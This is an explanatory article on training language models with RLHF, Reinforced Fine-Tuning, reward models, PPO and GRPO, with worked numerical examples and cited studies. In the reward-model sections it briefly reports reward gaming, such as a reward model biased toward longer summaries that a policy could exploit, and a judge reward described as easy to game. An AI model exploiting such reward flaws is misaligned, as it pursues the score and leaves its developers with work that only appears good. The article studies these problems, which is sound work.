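# RLHF and ReFT: training language models toward preferred outputs, compared with prompting

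## Models, weights, prompts and rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high predicted scores. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, released in late 2022. Reinforced Fine-Tuning (ReFT), which researchers at ByteDance published in January 2024, adjusts the model in the same way but bases the score on a check of the final answer. Prompting changes only the text given to the model. The best method for a task depends largely on whether someone can describe the desired output in words, check it with a program, or only recognise it on seeing it.

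### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a response, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it draws a special end marker. The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine the probabilities. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights.

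*REFT*, the ByteDance paper by Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), uses reinforcement learning terms, treating the question plus all tokens so far as the state and the next token as the action. The policy gives each action's probability in each state, so here the policy is the model itself. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 comes up 36% of the time. A response's probability is usually written π_θ(y | x), where x is the prompt, y is the response and θ is the weights.

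Someone who wants different responses can change the prompt x, by adding an instruction or a few worked examples, and the same weights then give a different distribution over y. They can instead change the weights θ, which shifts the distribution for the same x. A prompt affects the output only while it is part of the input, and anyone can read it and remove it. A change to the weights applies to every later prompt, including prompts nobody had in mind during training.

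Some methods fall between prompting and changing a model's weights. The survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) counts prefix-tuning and prompt-tuning among the early lightweight ways to adapt a model through its inputs. Both methods train a few input vectors that don't correspond to readable words and leave the weights frozen. Below, "prompting" means using text that a person could read.

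### Base models and supervised fine-tuning

A base model is the product of pre-training, in which it learns only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had RLHF and other training after pre-training, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops. Both outputs contain the right fact, but only the second reads as an answer to a question.

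Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step after pre-training. The trainers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the weights to make each response more probable. They minimise the sum of −log π(token | everything before it) over the tokens of the response. A token with a probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to this loss. Once training has raised that probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11.

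Luong and colleagues illustrate this with an item from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Weng earns $12 an hour babysitting, and the problem is to find her pay for 50 minutes. The example response converts 50 minutes to 5/6 of an hour and multiplies by 12 to get $10. Such intermediate reasoning is called a chain of thought (CoT). SFT trains the model to reproduce that solution token by token. Working out 20 cents a minute and multiplying by 50 would also be correct, but the training data usually hold only one solution per question, so SFT does not reward the alternative. Luong and colleagues designed ReFT to address this limitation.

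SFT can still improve results much more than examples in a prompt, at least on weak models. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on GSM8K. LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, solved 11.0% of the problems with eight worked examples in the prompt and 35.9% after SFT on the GSM8K training set. The larger LLaMA-33B solved 35.6% with prompting and 54.6% after SFT. The prompting figures come from Meta's own paper, so the set-ups may not match exactly. The gap shrank from about 25 points to 19 as the base model improved, and both models are far behind current ones, so the 2023 gap is a poor guide to the present one.

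### Rewards and one policy-gradient step

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and some procedure scores them, so no example response is needed. A response sampled for scoring is called a rollout, and its score is its reward. Suppose the model answers the Weng problem four times. It gets 10 in three rollouts, but in the fourth it multiplies 12 by 50 and gets 600. A check against the correct answer gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Training then shifts the weights to make the high-reward rollouts more likely. According to Lambert, SFT trains the model token by token toward one given text, whereas RLHF works on the response as a whole and also identifies responses to avoid.

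The shift itself usually comes from a policy-gradient method, and two responses are enough to show one. Call them A and B. Each has a logit, a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability:

π(A) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B)

Both logits start at 0, so each response has a probability of 50%. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, which makes the average reward J equal to 0.5. The gradient of J with respect to the logit of a response a is π(a) · (r(a) − J), so a step of size η gives

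new θ_a = θ_a + η · π(a) · (r(a) − J)

With η = 1, A's logit becomes 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 and B's becomes 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25. The softmax then gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%. A's probability rises to 73% after a second step and 80% after a third.

*Small steps no more* (2025), a theoretical paper on this algorithm, explains why the steps get smaller. With two actions, the expected change in the logit of the better one, A, is η · π(A) · (1 − π(A)) times the gap between the rewards. That product is largest when π(A) is 50% and close to zero when π(A) is near 0% or 100%. If A starts at 1%, the first step adds only about 0.01 to its logit, so a good response that the model hardly ever produces becomes more likely only very slowly. In practice, this kind of training cannot improve a model that never succeeds at the task, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement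 fine-tuning*.

The calculation above averages over both responses, but a real model has far too many possible responses for that, so training uses samples. The program draws one response, adds η · (1 − π) · r to its logit and subtracts η · π · r from the logit of every other response, where π is the probability of the response whose logit is being changed and r is the reward of the response drawn. If A is drawn, the logits move to 0.5 and −0.5. If B is drawn, the reward is 0 and the logits don't change. The average move is still 0.25, but each step is either 0.5 or 0.

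Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 before the update removes this noise and takes little computation. A's reward becomes +0.5 and B's −0.5, so the logits move to 0.25 and −0.25 whichever response is sampled. The difference between a reward and the expected reward is called the advantage. PPO and GRPO, the two most common update methods in this literature, differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

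*Small steps no more* proves that even the noisy version ends up at the best action with probability 1, for any constant step size, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, because the proof is for a table with one free logit per action. In a language model, all responses to all prompts share one set of weights, so a step that raises the probability of A also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody sampled.

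### The reference model and KL divergence

Partly because of that spillover, trainers keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning (usually the SFT model). They measure the policy's distance from it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match. After the single step above, the policy gives the two responses probabilities of 62% and 38%, while the reference gives them 50% each, so the divergence is 0.62 · log(0.62/0.50) + 0.38 · log(0.38/0.50), or about 0.03 in natural logarithms. If the reference had given A a probability of 0.1% and the policy had raised it to 50%, the divergence would be about 2.8. The divergence becomes large when the policy favors responses that the reference model almost never produced, where there is also the least reason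 to trust the reward.

A KL penalty subtracts this quantity, times a coefficient β, from the reward. At β = 0.05, one of the values Luong and colleagues use, the step from 50% to 62% adds a penalty of 0.0015 and raises the average reward by 0.12, so the penalty has little effect that early in training.

### RLHF, ReFT and prompting

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People compare its responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives higher scores to the responses people prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the original model (the policy) to score higher on the reward model, normally with a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model.

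ReFT starts with a short SFT warm-up, then uses reinforcement learning on the same questions. It computes the reward by comparing the final answer in each rollout with the known correct one, so it needs no separately trained reward model, as Luong and colleagues point out.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. A person rewrites the instructions or examples in the input and keeps the version that gives better output. In prompt optimization, a program does the rewriting.

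The original ReFT reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on human judgement of the response. On the Weng problem, a curt response and a patient one both receive a reward of 1 if they end in 10, as does a response that reaches 10 through two mistakes that cancel out. A reward model can distinguish the curt response from the patient one, but it may also give a high score to a fluent response with the wrong answer. ReFT can train a model toward a human preference only if someone has turned that preference into a check on the response.

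Current practice mostly combines the two kinds of training. Lambert describes post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training, as a many-stage process with three methods: SFT, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. RLHF dominates preference fine-tuning, which he associates largely with style and hard-to-quantify preferences. ReFT is an early case of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the result.

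### What ReFT and RFT stand for

Both abbreviations have more than one meaning in the literature, and a search for either turns up papers on quite different methods.

| Abbreviation | Full name | What training changes | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | Reinforced Fine-Tuning | The model's weights | A correct final answer |
| ReFT | Representation Finetuning | Small learned edits to activations; the weights stay frozen | Target outputs to imitate |
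| RFT | Reinforcement fine-tuning | The model's weights | A grader's score |
| RFT | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model's weights | The model's own correct responses, to imitate |

From here on, ReFT means Reinforced Fine-Tuning, and the other methods go by their full names.

Representation Finetuning appeared in April 2024, three months after the ByteDance paper. In *ReFT* (2024), Wu and colleagues freeze the model and learn an edit to its hidden representations, the vectors of activations that pass from layer to layer. Their main variant replaces a vector h with h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh). The matrix R picks out a few directions in h, the learned terms W and b set new values along those directions, and the rest of h stays unchanged. Training minimises the same token-by-token loss as SFT. It uses no rollouts or reward, so it is not reinforcement learning. *Representation Interventions Enable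 Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) still uses "ReFT" to mean representation finetuning.

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning resembles ReFT much more closely. The service samples several responses per prompt, scores them with a grader that the customer defines, and adjusts the weights with policy-gradient updates. The grader can be a plain string match or another model. Microsoft (2026) sells a service under the same name. OpenAI is closing its own. According to its *Deprecations*, a list of retirement dates, organisations new to fine-tuning have had no access since 7 May 2026, and active customers can create no new jobs from 6 January 2027. The service may in practice end sooner, because o4-mini, the only model that the guide lists for it, shuts down on 23 October 2026.

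Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is older than any of these. Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per question from an SFT model, threw out those with wrong answers or wrong calculations, kept one for each distinct list of equations, and fine-tuned on the original data plus the remaining solutions. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. LLaMA-33B did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after), which they attributed to its samples containing about half as many distinct solutions per question as LLaMA-7B's.

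Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is related to reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes its gradient as the SFT gradient with a weight of 1 on correct responses and 0 on wrong ones, the same rewards as in the example with A and B. But the samples come from the frozen SFT model rather than the changing policy, and wrong responses are dropped, whereas a negative advantage would lower their probability. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a paper on ranking items, calls this method RFT but notes that the update "is not online policy optimization". Its procedure sampled eight responses for each of 6,000 prompts and kept 1,940 in total for its 1.7-billion-parameter model. On the development data, no version of that model beat the SFT model it started from.

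## Collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model

To build a reward model, developers choose prompts, sample several responses to each, have people compare the responses, fit a network to the comparisons, and test it on comparisons they held back. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) showed that the approach works with modern neural networks by training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) used 64,832 comparisons between summaries to train language models to summarise Reddit posts.

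### How OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT

In early 2022, OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Most later RLHF pipelines follow the same outline. OpenAI took most of the prompts from customers who had typed them into its web interface. It kept at most 200 prompts per user and put all of each user's prompts in either the training data or the test data. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so the labellers wrote prompts to train the first model.

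| Training data | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Most of the responses came from SFT models, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. A labeller read the prompt, rated each response from 1 to 7, answered yes/no questions about it (such as whether it followed the instruction), and then ranked all the responses, with ties allowed.

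A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 reward-model prompts therefore produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties. To save money, they assigned most comparisons to only one labeler each.

The labellers were about 40 contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. The researchers hired candidates who flagged sensitive text and ranked responses much as they themselves did, and who wrote good responses to sensitive prompts. The soft cutoff for agreement with the researchers was 75%. Once hired, the labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with one another on 77.3%. Screening evidently isn't necessary for that level of agreement, though it may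 have improved the labels in other ways.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response instead of probabilities for the next token. People supply only choices, so the developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

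P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model gives a probability of σ(1), or 73%, that a labeller will choose A. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller chooses A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller chooses B. Training on a choice of A widens the gap between the scores, while training on a choice of B narrows it. The size of the change is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the other choice, which is 0.27 if the labeller chose A and 0.73 if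 the labeller chose B, so an unexpected label moves the scores more.

If 73 of 100 labellers choose A and 27 choose B, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. The gap therefore reflects how often people choose A, not necessarily how much better they think it is. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same predictions and loss as any other pair with the same gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons can only identify differences between rewards. Developers have to fix the zero point themselves, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own example responses averaged 0.

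One careless label can have a large effect under this loss. If the gap is 6 and someone clicks the wrong response, the loss is about 6. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9 · σ(gap) + 0.05. The same misclick then produces a loss of about 2.95, and the loss for any single label stays below 3.

The pairs from one ranking also overlap. With nine responses, each appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They got much better validation results by putting all the pairs from a prompt into one batch. This also took less computation, because the network processed each response only once.

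### Comparisons or ratings

Choosing between two responses doesn't require labellers to agree on a scale, as rating them does. One labeller's 5 may be another's 6, and a labeller may become stricter over an afternoon. A rating does seem to contain more information, since it indicates how good a response is, but Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning their preferences. People in their study took three to five seconds to compare each pair of video clips.

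Comparisons lose some information. A labeller who finds A slightly better and one who finds B dangerous may each produce a single label with the same weight. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs marked impossible to compare. InstructGPT's labellers also gave ratings, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

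### Experts or crowd workers

Labellers who can follow instructions may still judge quality differently from the developers. In an OpenAI project before the Reddit work, labellers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Their labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. With that much supervision, contractors can take the researchers' place in judging summaries of Reddit posts and similar work, where any careful reader can understand the source text.

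The case for experts is stronger when judging a response takes specialised knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. That keeps guesses out of the data but leaves few comparisons on those subjects for training the reward model. A confident wrong answer can also mislead labellers who don't skip. High agreement between labellers doesn't rule this out, because they may share the same misconception.

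Collecting more comparisons improves a reward model's accuracy slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, increasing the comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000 would add a little over three points. Labelling their training set took thousands of hours.

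### Whose preferences the score averages

Suppose 60 of 100 labellers always want a short answer and 40 always want a long one. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is log(60/40), or 0.41 in favour of the short answer. The gap would be the same if all 100 labellers were nearly indifferent and each chose the short answer 60% of the time. In both cases, a policy trained to maximise the score should give everyone short answers, which is harmless if the labellers are nearly indifferent but wrong for 40 of them if they are split. The InstructGPT data could not have shown which case applied either, because most pairs had only one label.

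Ouyang and colleagues disclosed that the labellers whose preferences they used were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the reward model's prompts, and the first customers admitted from the waiting list were OpenAI employees.

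The labelling instructions reflected the researchers' own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when ranking responses for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore rank the same two responses differently at the two stages. The researchers also asked labellers to favour responses that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions.

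Some evidence suggests that the scores reflected more than the tastes of the 40 labellers. Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted preferences with 69.6% accuracy for the left-out group and 72.4% for the groups used in training. But all five groups had passed the same screening test and read the same instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about people outside that pool. Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that can be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups, and giving more weight to the people a response affects.

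### Labels from a language model

Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in December 2022, replaces some human labels with labels from a language model. Developers write a list of principles, and the model chooses which of two responses to a prompt better fits one of those principles. The probabilities it gives to the two choices become the label. With the earlier scores of 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B, a label of 80% for A and 20% for B gives a loss of 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 1.31, or 0.51. Anthropic used these labels for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

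AI labels cost far less than human ones, and anyone can read the principles behind them. People's preferences still influence the labels through the wording of the principles and the earlier training of the judge, the model that compares responses. Careless mistakes by many people partly cancel out, but a judge that overrates long responses will do so in every batch.

Some developers now collect no new human labels. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rufus-Air* an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that uses public data and ends with an RLHF stage in which a judge model supplies the preference reward. They put this stage last because they considered its reward the easiest to game. The stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The creative-writing result was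 still below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the official release built on the same base model. A language model also picks the winners on Arena-Hard, so these gains show that training on one judge's preferences raised the scores given by another, which is weaker evidence than human comparisons would be.

### Testing on held-out comparisons

The simplest test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. InstructGPT's reward models did so about 72% of the time, but disagreement between people limits how high this figure can go. If two labellers agree on 72.6% of pairs, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single labeller only 73% to 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if people are unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, and the higher one if every pair splits 84 to 16. InstructGPT's reward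 models were therefore anywhere from close to the limit to 12 points below it, and the published figures don't show where in that range they fell.

Average accuracy can also hide a consistent bias. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether their larger reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so for 82.8% of the edits, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But for edits that shortened the summary, the figures were 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. The reward model was biased toward longer summaries, so a policy trained on it could get higher reward by writing more.

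Public benchmarks let researchers compare reward models from different developers. Each item in *RewardBench* (2024) has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, so random guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because most items have one correct response and three wrong ones, which lowers the score from guessing to 25% on those items. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests from real users, so reward models are less likely to have been trained on them. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on it than on the original.

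RewardBench 2 covers six areas and averages their scores. Four are factuality, maths, safety and "focus", which tests whether a response stays on topic. The fifth tests whether a response follows precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". The sixth, "ties", has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Scores of 2.0 for red, 1.8 for green and 0.5 for brown meet both conditions. If green scored 0.6, the order would still be correct, but training would push the policy toward red even though green is equally correct.

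The table shows some of Malik and colleagues' results, in percent. A scalar model outputs a score directly, while a judge is a language model that reads the responses and writes a verdict or rating.

| Reward model | Type | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
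| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 |

The top model is open and has only eight billion weights, but it ranks above much larger general-purpose models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Google and Anthropic have since released much stronger ones, so the ranking is probably out of date. The low scores for precise instructions are still informative. Malik and colleagues used short programs to decide which responses followed these instructions correctly, and the best reward model agreed with the programs only two thirds of the time, so a learned score is a poor substitute for a program when a program can check the requirement.

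### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the policy

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses (16 here) and the reward model picks one, without any change to the weights. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on seven tasks, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model will work in best-of-N sampling.

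RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The same team used 17 reward models to train one SFT model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised that average to about 60, roughly what a simpler method achieved on the same preference data without a reward model. Some of the top scorers did badly. These had started from a different model than the policy had, for instance Llama 3.1 Instruct rather than Tülu 3, even though both descend from the same Llama base model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one.

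Other papers have also found that a reward model's benchmark score may not predict how well it works in RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after RLHF. *R-Align* (2026) compares training the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two judges that had similar benchmark scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the size of the reward model mattered more than small differences in benchmark score. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made the policy's responses longer, while their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

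*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Accuracy counts all ranking errors equally, but their effect on training depends on how likely the policy is to produce the misranked responses. For example, a policy might produce three responses with probabilities of 5%, 45% and 50%, and their true rewards might be 1, 0.6 and 0. The average reward is then 0.32. In the policy-gradient step from the previous section, each logit moves in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. This product is 0.05 × 0.68 = 0.034 for the best response and 0.45 × 0.28 = 0.126 for the mediocre one, so training at first favours the mediocre response.

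Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response 0, no better than the worst. The average falls to 0.05, and the pushes become +0.048 for the best response and −0.023 for the mediocre one. The error lowers the reward model's accuracy but moves the policy toward the best response. Errors on responses that the policy almost never produces have hardly any effect, while a high score for a common bad response does considerable harm. Shang and colleagues proved results of this kind for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. They also built versions of ranking accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually tracked performance after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

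A benchmark may also measure the wrong people's preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individuals' preferences, and reports that its scores match results from both best-of-N sampling and PPO more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. For now, benchmark scores can help rule out weak reward models, but choosing among the good ones still requires a trial run of reinforcement learning on the actual policy, with a separate evaluation of its responses.

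## Updating the weights against a reward model

With a reward model, a program can score as many responses as the policy can write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective for training on those scores, with the KL penalty included:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy, and β is the penalty's coefficient. The penalty keeps the policy near responses that the reward model can score reliably. It also keeps responses varied, whereas maximising reward alone would favour a single top-scoring answer to each prompt.

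### The optimal policy

For a given reward and β, exactly one policy achieves the maximum:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 50% each, and A's reward is one point higher. Under the optimal policy, A is e^(1/β) times as likely as B. With β = 0.5, that factor is 7.4, so A's probability is 88%. With β = 0.1, it is about 22,000, and A's probability is over 99.9%.

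The 88% is a compromise between earning reward and avoiding the divergence penalty. Suppose A earns a reward of 1, the other response earns 0, and β is 0.5. Staying at 50% each gives an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty. Always choosing A gives a reward of 1 but a divergence of 0.69, which leaves 0.65 after the penalty. Choosing A 88% of the time gives 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.33, or 0.72, which is the highest result any split can reach.

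With β = 1, A gets 73%, which is also the share of labellers who would choose A under the Bradley–Terry model. A smaller β exaggerates the majority's preference. If 60% of labellers choose a short answer over a long one and the reference model produces both equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the short answer 98% of the time.

How often the optimal policy produces a response depends on both the response's reward and its probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces a response 0.1% of the time, and that response scores one point higher than every other. The optimal policy produces it only 0.7% of the time at β = 0.5, but 96% of the time at β = 0.1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β that worked with one reward model may be far too low or too high for another.

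Z(x) sums over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses that are exactly 100 tokens long. The sum is too large to compute, so training has to approach the optimum by sampling.

### One iteration of PPO

The early RLHF models, including InstructGPT, used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and so does ReFT. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

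At the start of each iteration, the program samples a response from the policy for each prompt in a batch and records the probability of every token. The reward model then scores the finished responses. Suppose one response has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and a score of 1.2.

The program then subtracts a KL penalty, β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), from the sampled response's score. On average, this penalty equals β times the KL divergence. The logarithm is a sum of one term per token, so implementations usually apply the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the last token. Suppose the reference model gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.25 and 0.8. Only the second differs from the policy's probability. Its term is log 2, or 0.69, which gives a penalty of 0.07 at β = 0.1. The token rewards are therefore 0, −0.07 and 1.2.

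Almost all of that reward arrives at the end, so it says little about which token deserves the credit. PPO estimates this with a value model, a network that reads the prompt and the text so far and predicts the reward still to come. Say it predicts 0.6 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 1.0 before the third. After the last token nothing is left, so the prediction is 0. Each token then has an error term:

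δ = reward at this token + prediction after it − prediction before it

The three values are 0, 0.33 and 0.20, which suggests that the second token improved the response most. PPO computes a token's advantage by adding to its δ the δ of each later token, multiplied by λ for every step of distance (and usually by a discount factor, set to 1 here). With λ = 0, the advantages are the three δ values, so they depend heavily on the value model's predictions. With λ = 1, they are 0.53, 0.53 and 0.20. Each is the reward that followed minus the value model's prediction at that point, so it depends less on the value model but varies more from sample to sample. Developers can also choose a λ between 0 and 1.

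Sampling is slow, so PPO makes several updates from the same batch. After the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and the advantages become less trustworthy as it moves on. PPO therefore tracks a ratio for each token, its current probability divided by its probability at sampling, and maximises the average of

min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and clip() holds the ratio between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The second token had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage, so its term stops rising once the probability reaches 0.6. Beyond that point the token adds nothing to the gradient. With a negative advantage, the push would stop at 0.4.

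The probability can still move past the clipping limit, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. The minimum in the formula lets PPO correct some of these side effects. If the token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.35 despite its positive advantage, the ratio is 0.7 and the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient pushes the probability back up.

The program also trains the value model to predict the observed rewards more accurately. Then it discards the batch and starts the next iteration by sampling new responses from the updated policy.

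Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. Without clipping it averaged −0.39, worse than the random policy. Replacing the clip with a KL penalty gave 0.74 at best. These were tiny networks controlling robots, so the results support limiting each step but don't show which ε suits a language model. The KL penalty in that experiment measured the distance from the policy that collected the latest batch, while RLHF's penalty measures the distance from a fixed reference model.

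PPO needs four networks, each possibly as large as a language model: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The reference and reward models stay fixed. The policy and value model are trained, so they take several times as much memory per weight to store gradients and the optimizer's running averages. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) names the value model as a main source of PPO's overhead.

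### GRPO and comparisons within a group

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the expected reward. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes GRPO as a standard recipe for reasoning models. In the form that Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) give in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the advantage is

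A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four responses earn 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.287, so the advantages are about 1.22, 0.17, 0.17 and −1.57. GRPO gives every token in a response that response's advantage, so a brilliant sentence gets the same advantage as a clumsy one in the same response. PPO's value model is meant to distinguish between them.

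If all four responses earn 0.7, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt. The same happens if all four earn 0 or all four earn 1, because the advantages depend only on differences within the group. Such ties are common when each reward is either 0 or 1. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta skipped these prompts, which made up roughly half of the maths problems in each batch of one of their training runs.

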